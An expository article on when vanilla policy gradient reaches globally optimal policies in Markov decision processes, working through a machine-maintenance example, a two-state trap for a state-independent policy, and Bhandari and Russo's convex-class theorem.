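# Global optimality of vanilla policy gradient in general Markov decision processes, and the role of a convex policy class

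## Policy gradient and the meaning of a global optimum

Policy gradient methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to make sequences of decisions from the costs that follow. The rule for choosing actions, called the policy, has adjustable parameters. The algorithm estimates how the expected total cost would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) lists applications in robotics, manufacturing, queue scheduling, ambulance redeployment and arcade games. Most deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, uses methods developed from the same idea.

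The theory of policy gradient methods lagged behind their use in practice. Gradient descent reliably finds the lowest point of a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The total cost is not a convex function of the policy, and for non-convex functions the textbook guarantee is only that descent ends up at a flat point. That point may be the lowest one, but it may also be a higher local minimum or a saddle point. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, pointed out that this guarantee left open whether the methods reach the best policy even when the policy class is rich enough to contain it. The answer depends on the decision problem and on which policies the parameters can express.

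### A decision problem with costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for the next state s′, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution ρ over the initial state. At each step, the controller observes the state and chooses an action. The process is called "Markov" because the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A cost incurred t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ.

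As a small example, a workshop has one machine that is either good or worn. Each day the owner either runs it as it is or maintains it. Let γ = 0.9, and let ρ put probability 1/2 on each state.

| State | Action | Cost | Next state | Total cost if the owner never maintains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 0 | worn | 18 |
| good | maintain | 1 | good | 17.2 |
| worn | run | 2 | worn | 20 |
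| worn | maintain | 3 | good | 19.2 |

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. For the machine, a policy consists of the probability p of maintaining it when it is good and the probability q of maintaining it when it is worn. A parameterisation maps a parameter vector θ to a policy π_θ, and the policy class is the set of all policies it can produce. If p and q can each take any value from 0 to 1, the class contains every policy. If the owner refuses to maintain a good machine, the class is smaller, because p is fixed at 0 and only q can vary.

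### Values, improvement and occupancy

The value V_π(s) is the expected total discounted cost of following π from state s. Averaging it over the initial distribution gives the number that policy gradient tries to lower, V(π) = Σ_s ρ(s) V_π(s). (Some authors, Bhandari and Russo among them, multiply this by 1 − γ, which changes constants and nothing else.) The Q-function Q_π(s, a) is the cost of taking action a now and following π afterwards:

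Q_π(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V_π(s′).

The last column of the table gives the Q-function of the policy "never maintain". This policy has value 18 from a good machine and 20 from a worn one, so V(π) = 19. The advantage of an action is A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s). With costs, an action with a negative advantage improves on the current policy, and here maintenance has advantage −0.8 in both states.

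Two operators organise these calculations. Each takes a function J from states to numbers, which one may read as the bill from tomorrow on, and returns the bill from today on:

(T_π J)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) J(s′) ]

(T J)(s) = min_a [ c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) J(s′) ]

In the Bellman operator T_π, the current action follows π. In the Bellman optimality operator T, it is the action that minimizes current plus expected future cost. The value function V_π is the only bounded fixed point of T_π, and the optimal value function V⋆ is the only bounded fixed point of T. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single policy π⋆ attains V⋆ from every state.

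The policy improvement step replaces π by a policy π⁺ that picks the action with the lowest Q_π in each state, so T_π⁺ V_π = T V_π. The new policy is never worse, because V_π⁺ ≤ T V_π ≤ V_π in every state. For the machine, the step leads from "never maintain" to "always maintain". Here T V_π is 17.2 for a good machine and 19.2 for a worn one, while V_π⁺ is 10 and 12. "Always maintain" is already optimal, with V(π⋆) = 11. Policy iteration, the classical algorithm, repeats this step. Its weakness is that it chooses an action separately in each state, and a policy class with few parameters may contain no policy that makes all those choices.

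The occupancy d_π(s) is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s when started from ρ:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s).

These shares add up to one, and V(π) is the average cost per step under d_π multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Under "never maintain", the machine is good only on the first day, and only in half the cases, so the occupancy is 0.05 for good and 0.95 for worn, and V(π) = 10 × 0.95 × 2 = 19. Every policy satisfies d_π(s) ≥ (1 − γ)ρ(s), because the first day contributes (1 − γ)ρ(s) to the occupancy.

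From Q_π and d_π comes the one-step objective, the average over visited states of the cost of using a candidate policy π′ for one step and π afterwards:

B_π(π′) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) Q_π(s, a).

With π fixed at "never maintain", this function is 19.9 − 0.04p − 0.76q for a candidate policy with maintenance probabilities p and q. It is linear in p and q, whereas the true cost V is markedly nonlinear.

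### The policy gradient theorem and REINFORCE

Changing θ changes the actions, and through them the states that come up later. One might expect the gradient of V to involve the derivative of the occupancy, which would be awkward to estimate without knowing P. The policy gradient theorem, whose standard form goes back to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, removes that worry:

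∇V(π_θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q_π(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a|s), with π = π_θ.

The proof is recursive. Applying the product rule to V_π(s₀) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s₀) Q_π(s₀, a) gives two terms. The first comes from the change in the first action's probabilities, and since ∇π = π ∇log π, it equals the expectation of Q_π(s₀, a₀) ∇log π_θ(a₀|s₀). The second comes from the change in the probabilities of later actions, and it equals γ times the expected gradient of V_π(s₁). Expanding that gradient in the same way, and repeating at each later step, gives a contribution of γᵗ E[Q_π(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)] from each time t. The sum over t is 1/(1 − γ) times an average over d_π.

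Bhandari and Russo restate the theorem in a form that is important for global optimality. The gradient of V at π_θ is 1/(1 − γ) times the gradient of the one-step objective B_π(π′) with respect to the candidate π′, evaluated at π′ = π_θ. For the machine, the one-step slopes of −0.04 and −0.76 become −0.4 and −7.6 for V. At the current policy, the long-run and one-step problems are therefore the same to first order, up to this constant factor.

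REINFORCE, an algorithm due to Ronald Williams, replaces the expectations by a sample. Run π_θ once, record the states, actions and costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, and compute

ĝ = Σ_t γᵗ Ĉ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t), where Ĉ_t = c_t + γc_{t+1} + γ²c_{t+2} + …

Given s_t and a_t, the expected value of Ĉ_t is Q_π(s_t, a_t). So ĝ is an unbiased estimator of the right-hand side of the theorem, apart from a small error if the run is cut short. The formula is convenient because it contains no transition probabilities, but the estimate is noisy because Ĉ_t adds up the randomness of a whole run.

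Vanilla policy gradient is plain descent on the parameters, θ ← θ − η∇V(π_θ), with step size η; REINFORCE is its sampled form. Natural policy gradient first multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_θ ∇log π_θᵀ over visited states and actions, which measures how much a change in the parameters changes the policy. The vanilla gradient weights each state by how often it is visited. For the machine, maintenance has an advantage of −0.8 in both states, but its slope is −0.4 when the machine is good and −7.6 when it is worn, because the machine is seldom good. With a table of softmax parameters (action probabilities proportional to exp θ_{s,a}), the Fisher matrix cancels this weighting, and the natural step lowers each θ_{s,a} in proportion to its advantage. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the natural method then comes within ε of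 the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps for rewards between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of states. Such a guarantee does not carry over to the vanilla method.

### Stationary, optimal, best in class

A stationary point is a parameter value θ at which no small feasible change lowers the cost to first order: ⟨∇V(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed θ′. If θ is unconstrained, this means ∇V(θ) = 0. With constraints, the gradient can be nonzero at a stationary point. For example, "always maintain" is stationary even though the slopes of V there are −7.6 in p and −0.4 in q, because both probabilities are already 1 and cannot increase.

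The global optimum is the lowest cost of any policy, which is 11 in the machine example. The best in class is the lowest cost within the policy class. If the class contains only policies that never maintain a good machine, the best choice is q = 1, at a cost of 15, and no method that searches only this class can do better. A guarantee that policy gradient reaches the global optimum must therefore show that stationary points are as good as the best in class and that the class contains a policy as good as the global optimum.

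Non-convexity puts the first part in doubt, and the cost is non-convex even in the two-state workshop. If the owner never maintains a worn machine (q = 0), the cost is 19 at p = 0 and 15 at p = 1. A convex cost would be at most 17 at p = 1/2, but the actual cost is about 18.6. Maintaining a good machine half the time lowers the cost only slightly, because the machine soon wears out anyway and then stays worn.

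Suppose V is β-smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, and θ is unconstrained. Gradient descent with step size 1/β then reaches a point where the gradient is small. Jamieson's *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO* shows that the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps is at most 2β times the initial gap to the optimum, divided by T. This follows because each step lowers the cost by at least the squared gradient norm over 2β, and the total drop cannot exceed the initial gap. The argument does not show that the cost is low where the gradient is small.

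### Gradient dominance

The missing link is an inequality that bounds the gap to the optimum by a measure of the gradient. In its quadratic form it is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. A function f with minimum f⋆ satisfies it if, for some μ > 0 and every x,

½ ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ (f(x) − f⋆).

At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the gap on the right must be zero too. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = x² + 3 sin² x, which satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32.

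The function is not convex, since its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, equals −4 at x = π/2. Its slope is 2x + 3 sin 2x, so with u = 2x, a stationary point must satisfy u = −3 sin u. Any solution has |u| ≤ 3 < π. If 0 < u < π, then sin u is positive and the equation fails, and by symmetry it also fails for −π < u < 0. The only stationary point is therefore x = 0, the global minimum. The inequality also holds by a wide margin near x = 2.19, where the curve is flattest away from the minimum. The slope there is about 1.54 and the height about 6.78, so the left side is about 1.19 and the right side about 0.21.

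Changing the coefficient from 3 to 5 gives x² + 5 sin² x, which has a local minimum near x = 2.45 with a value of about 8. Gradient descent can get stuck there, and no μ > 0 satisfies the inequality. Both functions are non-convex, so non-convexity alone does not determine whether gradient descent reaches the global minimum.

Gradient dominance also gives a convergence rate. If f is L-smooth, a step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), which by the inequality is at least μ/L times the current gap. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/L. For x² + 3 sin² x, L is 8, and the guaranteed factor is 1 − 1/256. The condition is stronger than having no suboptimal stationary points. The function x²/(1 + x²) has its only stationary point at its minimum, but far from the minimum its slope approaches zero while its value stays near 1, so descent from there can take arbitrarily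 long.

Policies are often constrained, for example to probabilities between 0 and 1, and the gradient need not vanish at a constrained optimum. Bhandari and Russo use a version of the condition that allows for this. In its weaker form, which they call degree one, the gap V(θ) − min V is at most a constant times the largest value of ⟨∇V(θ), θ − θ′⟩ over all allowed θ′. This largest value is zero exactly at stationary points. If the function is smooth and the set is bounded, the gap then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T after T steps of projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest allowed point. The quadratic form, degree two, gives the geometric rate above when there are no constraints.

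### The two standard cases

A tabular problem has finitely many states and actions, numbering |S| and |A|, and the policy's parameters are the probabilities π(a|s) themselves. Agarwal and colleagues proved that V then satisfies gradient dominance of degree one, with a constant that depends on a coverage ratio, which measures how well ρ covers the states an optimal policy visits. Every stationary point is therefore a global optimum if ρ gives every state positive probability. Projected gradient descent reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps proportional to |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) times the square of the coverage ratio.

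The bound is a worst case. For the workshop, with costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it comes to more than 800 million steps for ε = 1. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) improved the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε, and *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes* (2023) showed that the method stops after finitely many steps for any constant step size. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a version for total costs without discounting. The softmax table is a harder case because its best policy usually lies at infinite parameter values.

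The other case is older and comes from control theory. In linear-quadratic control, the state x and the action u are vectors, the next state is a linear function of both, and the cost is quadratic in both. The optimal policy is linear, u = −Kx for a matrix K, so it is natural to run gradient descent on K. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) shows that the cost is not convex in K, because with three or more state dimensions two matrices can each have finite cost while their average has infinite cost. It still proves that, if the random initial state varies in every direction, the cost satisfies quadratic gradient dominance and gradient descent converges from any K of finite cost in a number of steps that grows only like log(1/ε). Dominance alone does not give this rate, because the cost goes to infinity where the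 system becomes unstable and so is not smooth overall. The proof also has to show that the steps never reach the unstable region.

Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that vanilla gradient descent with noisy gradient estimates needs on the order of 1/ε interactions with the linear-quadratic system, up to logarithmic factors, and only a handful per update. Their convergence argument requires an initial K that keeps the system stable, and otherwise uses only two properties of the problem, local smoothness and gradient dominance.

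Neither case is much of a guide to the problems people use policy gradient to solve. The tabular proof compares the current policy with one that takes the best action in each state separately, and that policy is available only because the class contains every policy. A table for a board game like Go or for a robot with a camera would need more entries than any computer can hold. The linear-quadratic class is small and contains the optimum, but the proof of Fazel and colleagues relies on closed formulas that exist because the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Almost all practical problems have arbitrary dynamics and costs, as in the tabular case, but a policy class far smaller than the set of all policies, as in the linear-quadratic case. A general result needs conditions on the MDP and the policy class that together make every stationary point a global optimum.

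## A two-state problem in which policy gradient gets stuck

Bhandari and Russo show that policy gradient can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even when the policy class is convex and contains an optimal policy. Their example has two states and one parameter, so it can be worked through by hand.

### The cost curve

The problem has two states, left and right, and two actions, "left" and "right", which set the next state. Staying in the left state costs 1 per step, staying in the right state costs nothing, and switching costs 2 in either direction. From the left state, the controller can stay forever at a total cost of 1/(1 − γ), or switch once at a cost of 2 and then stay on the right at no further cost. Switching costs less when γ > 1/2, and "always right" is then the optimal policy from both states.

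The optimal policy plays "right" in both states, so it seems reasonable to search only among policies that ignore the state. Such a policy has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, the probability of playing "right" in each state, and θ = 1 is optimal.

DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, plot the cost for γ = 0.8 and an initial distribution ρ with probability 0.6 on the left state and 0.4 on the right. The formula takes only a few lines. A step that begins in the left state costs (1 − θ)·1 + θ·2 = 1 + θ on average, and a step that begins in the right state costs (1 − θ)·2 = 2 − 2θ. The first step therefore costs

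0.6(1 + θ) + 0.4(2 − 2θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ.

At every later step, the state is simply the previous action, so it is the right state with probability θ. The average cost of such a step is

(1 − θ)(1 + θ) + θ(2 − 2θ) = 1 + 2θ − 3θ².

The discount factors of the later steps, 0.8 + 0.64 + …, add up to 4, so

V(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

The cost is 5.4 at θ = 0, rises to about 6.67 at θ = 0.325 and falls to 1.2 at θ = 1. The slope is 7.8 − 24θ, so gradient descent from any θ below 0.325 decreases θ to 0. With a step size of 0.01, it reaches θ = 0 from θ = 0.30 in 12 steps and θ = 1 from θ = 0.35 in 16 steps. At θ = 0 the slope is positive and θ cannot go any lower, so θ = 0 is a stationary point of the constrained problem. Every θ strictly between 0 and 0.65 has a higher cost than θ = 0, so a method that improves the policy in small steps cannot leave θ = 0.

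The loss can be arbitrarily large. With γ = 0.99 and the same ρ, "always left" has a cost of 100.4 and "always right" still has a cost of 1.2, but descent from any θ below about 1/3 ends at "always left".

Policy gradient reaches the optimum if the controller starts at θ = 0.5, choosing left and right with equal probability. If the controller instead has four actions, three of which lead left, and starts by choosing among them uniformly, it plays "right" with probability 0.25, and policy gradient ends up at θ = 0.

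Making θ a logistic function of an unconstrained parameter w does not help. The slope in w is the slope in θ times the positive factor θ(1 − θ), so w drifts towards minus infinity and the cost tends to 5.4. Natural policy gradient fails too, because with one parameter the Fisher information matrix is a single positive number, and dividing by it changes the length of a step but not its direction.

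### The gradient at "always left"

The policy gradient theorem explains the positive slope at θ = 0. "Always left" has cost 5 from the left state and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 from the right state. The process can be in the right state only at the first step, with probability 0.4, so the occupancy of that state is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

| State | Occupancy | Q-value of "left" | Q-value of "right" | Advantage of "right" |
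|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.92 | 5 | 6.8 | +1.8 |
| right | 0.08 | 6 | 4.8 | −1.2 |

Raising θ shifts probability from "left" to "right" in both states at once. The slope is therefore 1/(1 − γ) = 5 times the average of the last column:

5 × (0.92 × 1.8 − 0.08 × 1.2) = 7.8,

which agrees with the formula for V. Playing "right" once would save money in the right state, but the policy is hardly ever there, and the loss in the left state outweighs the saving.

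The same comparison appears in the one-step objective. With the current policy fixed at "always left", a candidate with probability θ′ has the one-step objective 5.08 + 1.56θ′. This is lowest at θ′ = 0, so "always left" minimizes its own one-step objective within the class.

For other values of θ, "right" costs 1.8 − 2.4θ more than "left" in the left state and 1.2 + 2.4θ less in the right state. Weighted by the time spent in each state, these differences cancel at the top of the hump, θ = 0.325, where the left and right occupancies are 0.66 and 0.34 and 0.66 × 1.02 = 0.34 × 1.98. For larger θ, the process spends enough time in the right state that the saving there outweighs the extra cost in the left state, even though "right" only becomes the better action in the left state when θ > 0.75.

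### Which condition fails

Policy gradient gets stuck in this example even though the policy class is convex and contains an optimal policy. The class is convex because averaging the policies with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ state by state gives the policy with parameter (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. The one-step objective is also linear in the candidate's parameter, so the one-step problem has no bad stationary points. Poor exploration and gradient noise don't explain the failure either, because at θ = 0.3 the policy visits both states and tries both actions often, and the calculation uses exact gradients.

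The policy class is not closed under policy improvement, which requires that for every policy in the class, some policy in the class can carry out the improvement step. For "always left", the improvement step picks "left" in the left state (5 against 6.8) and "right" in the right state (4.8 against 6). No single θ can express this "stay put" policy.

Policy iteration, which has no such restriction, solves the problem in two steps. The first step gives "stay put", which costs 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. Under that policy the right state incurs no further cost, so moving there from the left state costs 2 in total, compared with 5 for staying, and the second step gives "always right". The cost falls from 5.4 to 3 to 1.2. The policy class contains the first and last of these policies but not "stay put".

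Changing the initial distribution ρ does not help. If ρ puts weight p on the left state, the slope at θ = 0 is 6 + 3p. This is at least 6 even when every run starts on the right, because "always left" leaves the right state at once and then stays on the left. The choice of ρ only moves the top of the hump, between θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.375. For a general discount factor γ, the slope at θ = 0 is 2γ/(1 − γ) − 2 + 3p, which is positive for every p when γ > 1/2. So whenever "always right" is better than "always left" from the left state, policy gradient can get stuck at "always left" for any initial distribution.

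Policy gradient no longer gets stuck if each state has its own probability of playing "right". At "always left", the slope is now 8.28 in the left state's probability and −0.48 in the right state's. Descent keeps the first at 0 and raises the second. Once the second passes 0.75, the right state's cost-to-go is low enough that moving there from the left state reduces the total cost, so the first probability starts to rise too. Both end at 1. This requires ρ to put some weight on the right state, since otherwise "always left" never visits it and the slope in its probability is zero.

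Policy gradient does not always get stuck when the policy class is not closed under policy improvement. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, describe a problem with three states in which the policy again uses the same action probabilities in every state. From a central state, each of the two actions leads to a different outer state. Either action then leads back to the centre, but repeating the action that led to the outer state costs 1. If α is the probability of the first action, the cost is a constant plus a positive multiple of α² + (1 − α)². This is convex, so descent finds the best policy in the class, at α = 1/2. The class is not closed because the improvement step chooses a different action in each outer state. The class also lacks a globally optimal policy, which would avoid the cost by taking, in each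 outer state, the action that did not lead there.

The shared parameter is also harmless when the controller makes only one decision. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example in which the controller starts in one of two states with equal probability and acts once. A risky action gains 10 in the first state and loses 100 in the second, and the other action is worth 0 in both. If the controller must take the risky action with the same probability x in both states, the expected cost is 45x. Policy gradient lowers x to 0, which is the best policy in the class, even though the two states call for different actions. The cost is linear in x because there is only one decision. In this section's two-state problem, the hump comes from the θ² term, which exists only because one action affects the cost of the next.

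### One deviation at a time

DeWeese and Qu attribute the trap to what they call the myopic character of the policy gradient. Suppose the policy is "always left" and θ rises from 0 to a tiny value ε. At each step the controller now plays "right" with probability ε, independently of the other steps. A particular run with one "right" has a probability of order ε, and a run with two has a probability of order ε². Dividing the change in cost by ε and letting ε go to zero leaves only the contribution of runs with a single "right". The derivative therefore measures the effect of deviating from "always left" once and then returning to it. This is why the theorem contains the ordinary Q-function, which is the expected cost of taking one action and then following the current policy.

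In the two-state problem, a single deviation from the left state raises the total cost because the controller incurs one cost for leaving and another for returning. Starting from the left state, one "right" followed by "always left" costs 6.8, compared with 5 for never leaving. Two "rights" in a row cost 5.84, three cost 5.07 and four cost 4.46. A long enough stay on the right offsets the cost of leaving and returning, but such stays contribute nothing to the derivative at θ = 0.

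The large saving that makes "always right" optimal appears only in the second-order term. After the first step, the cost of each step depends only on the last two actions. It is 1 for "left, left", 2 for either mixed pair and 0 for "right, right". Replacing one "left" in "left, left" with "right" adds 1, so if the effects of two replacements simply added up, "right, right" would cost 3. It therefore saves 3 relative to that sum. At each of these steps, "right, right" occurs with probability θ², and the discount factors over these steps add up to 4, which gives the term −12θ². The slope of this term is zero at θ = 0.

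The gradient is still the correct slope of V. If each state had its own probability, information about single deviations would be enough, because playing "right" in the right state increases the return by itself, and the controller could do so without also playing "right" in the left state. The shared parameter ties this useful deviation to a harmful one. DeWeese and Qu propose a modified gradient that evaluates a choice held for k steps, and in this problem k = 3 is enough to keep policy gradient from getting stuck.

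*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a game-theoretic version of the same reading of the gradient. It studies a player who may forget earlier observations and must therefore act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. The shared θ puts the controller in a similar position, since it cannot use the fact that it is already in the right state. For such players, the partial derivative of the expected payoff with respect to an action's probability is the sum, over the indistinguishable situations, of the payoff from taking that action once there and playing as before everywhere else. The first-order optima are therefore the strategies from which no single deviation is profitable. In the two-state problem these are θ = 0, θ = 1 and the top of the hump, where the controller is indifferent.

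The same trap can arise with more than one parameter. DeWeese and Qu describe two cooperating agents, each in state 0 or 1 and each able to see only its own state. At every step, each agent picks its next state. Together they earn 3 if both pick 0 and 10 if both pick 1, and each agent incurs a penalty of 5 whenever it changes state. With γ = 0.9 and an initial distribution that covers all four joint states, the total cost is −95.8 if both always pick 1 and −24.2 if both always pick 0. DeWeese and Qu tried all 16 deterministic joint policies as one-step deviations from "both always pick 0", and none of them lowered the average cost. Even if both agents switch to 1 together, they incur the penalty once for switching and again when the old policy returns them to 0.

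## The 2019 proof and its assumption of a convex policy class

Theorem 1 in the first version of Bhandari and Russo's paper, posted in June 2019, gives four conditions under which every stationary point of the total cost is globally optimal. It assumes no particular form for the dynamics or the costs. One condition is closure under policy improvement, which the two-state problem violates. Another is that the policy class is convex, which is true in the two-state problem but not for most policy classes used in practice.

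### The four assumptions

The theorem treats a policy as a function that assigns to each state s a point π(s) in a convex set of actions. This covers deterministic choices from a continuum, as in a control problem where π(s) may be a vector of forces. It also covers random choices among finitely many actions, where π(s) is the vector of their probabilities and Q_π(s, π′(s)) is the average of the Q-values under the probabilities π′(s).

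1. Closure: for every policy π in the class, the class also contains a policy π⁺ that minimizes Q_π(s, ·) in every state s.
2. Convex Q-functions: for every π in the class and every state s, Q_π(s, a) is a convex function of the action a.
3. Convex class: the class contains every weighted state-by-state average of any two of its policies. In addition, for every θ and every policy π′ in the class, some direction u in parameter space moves the policy straight towards π′, meaning that the derivative of π_{θ+αu}(s) with respect to α at α = 0 is π′(s) − π_θ(s) in every state.
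4. Regularity: the derivatives in the policy gradient theorem and the chain rule exist.

Bhandari and Russo also assume that the initial distribution ρ gives every state positive probability.

The third assumption has two parts, because a convex policy class alone does not guarantee that changing the parameters can move the policy along a straight line within the class. Suppose the workshop owner sets the maintenance probability in each state to 1/2 + 4θ³, with a separate θ between −1/2 and 1/2 for each of the two states. The class still contains every policy, so it is convex and closed. But the derivative of 4θ³ is zero at θ = 0, so the policy that maintains half the time in both states is a stationary point, although "always maintain" is cheaper. The second part of the assumption rules out such parameterisations.

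### The proof, line by line

If the policy π = π_θ is not optimal, the proof constructs a direction in which the cost falls, which shows that θ is not a stationary point.

Closure supplies the target, because it puts the improved policy π⁺ in the class.

The next line is the only one that uses convexity of the class. Since π and π⁺ both belong to the class, so does (1 − α)π + απ⁺ for every α between 0 and 1. In other words, the segment from π to π⁺ stays in the class. The second part of the assumption then gives a direction u along which the policy starts to move down this segment:

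d/dα π_{θ+αu}(s) = π⁺(s) − π(s) at α = 0, in every state s.

The policy gradient theorem and the chain rule turn this movement of the policy into a change in cost:

d/dα V(π_{θ+αu}) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π(s) ⟨∇_a Q_π(s, π(s)), π⁺(s) − π(s)⟩.

Now convexity of Q comes in. A convex function lies above its tangents, so each inner product is at most Q_π(s, π⁺(s)) − Q_π(s, π(s)). The first of these terms is (T V_π)(s), because π⁺ minimizes Q_π, and the second is V_π(s). Therefore

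d/dα V(π_{θ+αu}) ≤ −1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π(s) [V_π(s) − (T V_π)(s)].

The bracket is the Bellman error, the amount by which the improvement step lowers the cost in state s, and it is never negative. At a stationary point the left side cannot be negative, so the Bellman error is zero in every state that π visits. Since ρ covers every state, π visits them all, and V_π = T V_π everywhere. The only bounded solution of this equation is V⋆, so π is optimal.

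In the workshop, the Bellman error under "never maintain" is 0.8 in both states and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the bound on the slope towards "always maintain" is −8. The slopes of V with respect to the two maintenance probabilities are −0.4 and −7.6, which add up to −8, so the bound is exact here. It is exact whenever there are finitely many actions, because Q is then linear in the action probabilities and equals its tangent.

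With continuous actions, the cost can fall faster than the theorem guarantees. Let the state x be a number, the next state x + u and the cost x² + u², with γ = 1/2 and an initial state of 1 or −1. The policy u = −x has a total cost of 2. The improvement step minimizes x² + u² + (x + u)², which gives u = −x/2 and lowers this expression from 2 to 1.5 at the initial state. The theorem therefore guarantees that the cost has a slope of at most −0.5 towards the improved policy, and the true slope is −1.

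The proof can also be split into two steps. First, the one-step objective is a convex function on a convex class, so a stationary point minimizes it over the whole class. Closure then implies that choosing an action separately in each state could not lower the objective further. At "always left" in the two-state problem, the first step holds but the second fails, because the class does not contain the improved policy "stay put".

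### What the theorem leaves open about speed

Theorem 1 concerns the points where descent can stop and gives no convergence rate. In the softmax table, for example, the required direction is u_{s,a} = π⁺(a|s)/π_θ(a|s) − 1 for each state and action. Differentiating the softmax confirms that this moves the policy straight towards π⁺. If the better of two actions has probability 0.01, the two components of u are 99 and −1. The theorem bounds the slope along u, and dividing by the length of u makes the bound on the gradient about a hundred times weaker.

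The optimal softmax policy also usually lies at infinite parameter values, so every finite θ is suboptimal and the theorem implies that the gradient is nonzero at every finite θ. The parameters could still grow without bound during descent while the policy stays bad. Agarwal and colleagues therefore wrote that the 2019 results apply to projected gradient steps on the probabilities but not to gradient steps on softmax parameters. Bhandari and Russo encountered small gradients in their experiments, which included a random MDP with 100 states and 20 actions. They divided each initial step size by the norm of the gradient and reported that this helped greatly.

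### Four kinds of convexity

The theorem assumes that the policy class is convex and that Q is convex in the action. It does not assume that the total cost V is convex in the policy. Convexity of the policy class is also a different condition from convexity of the set of allowed parameters.

With finitely many actions, Q is linear in the action probabilities, so it is convex in the action. With continuous actions and deterministic policies, assuming that Q is convex in the action excludes some problems. For example, suppose the controller makes a single decision, a real number a, at a cost of a² + 5 sin² a. The class of all decisions is convex and closed under policy improvement, but gradient descent can get stuck at the local minimum near a = 2.45. The assumption holds in linear-quadratic control, because the Q-function of any stable linear policy is a convex quadratic in the action.

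The total cost is not convex in the policy, as the workshop has shown, or in the parameters of a softmax table. In an example by Agarwal and colleagues, the controller earns a reward of 1 only by making the right choice in two states in a row. If x and y are the probabilities of those choices, the total cost is −xy. The policies (3/4, 3/4) and (1/4, 1/4) have costs of −9/16 and −1/16, which average to −5/16. The midpoint of their softmax parameters gives the policy (1/2, 1/2), whose cost of −1/4 is higher than that average.

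The cost does become linear after a change of variables. Let λ(s, a) = d_π(s)π(a|s) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Then V is 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of λ(s, a)c(s, a), which is linear in λ, but the map from policies to λ is not linear. If the workshop owner never maintains a worn machine, the cost is 19 at p = 0 and 15 at p = 1. Averaging the two sets of shares gives a policy that costs 17, but its maintenance probability is 10/11 rather than 1/2.

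*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) assumes that the parameters and the occupancy shares λ correspond one to one and that both form closed convex sets. Every stationary point is then globally optimal for any cost that is convex in λ. Policies written as tables of probabilities satisfy the assumption when ρ covers every state. The convexity here is that of the set of occupancy shares, whereas Theorem 1 concerns averages of policies taken state by state.

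In most applications the parameter set is convex because it consists of all real vectors, but this does not imply that the policy class is convex. The parameter set and the policy class coincide when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, or when the parameter is the matrix K in u = −Kx. Even then, Fazel and colleagues showed that in linear-quadratic control the matrices K with finite cost need not form a convex set.

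In two dimensions, suppose the next state is the action, so that each step multiplies the state by −K. The matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) brings any state to zero in two steps, and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0). Their average has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and it doubles the length of the state (1, 1) at every step, so its cost without discounting is infinite. The proof of Theorem 1 still holds because it takes a derivative at the start of the segment, and every matrix close enough to a stable one is also stable. A classical result of control theory guarantees that the improvement step leads from a stable linear policy to another stable linear policy.

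### Which policy classes are convex

A policy class is convex if averaging the actions, or the action probabilities, of any two members in each state gives another member. The following table shows which common classes are convex.

| Policy class | Average of two members | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| All tabular policies | another table of probabilities | yes |
| Linear deterministic policies, u = −Kx | the linear policy with the average matrix | yes |
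| State-aggregated policies, with one set of probabilities per group of states | again constant within each group | yes |
| Threshold policies | accepts some offers with probability 1/2 | no |
| Base-stock policies, which order stock up to a fixed level | orders that match no single level | no |
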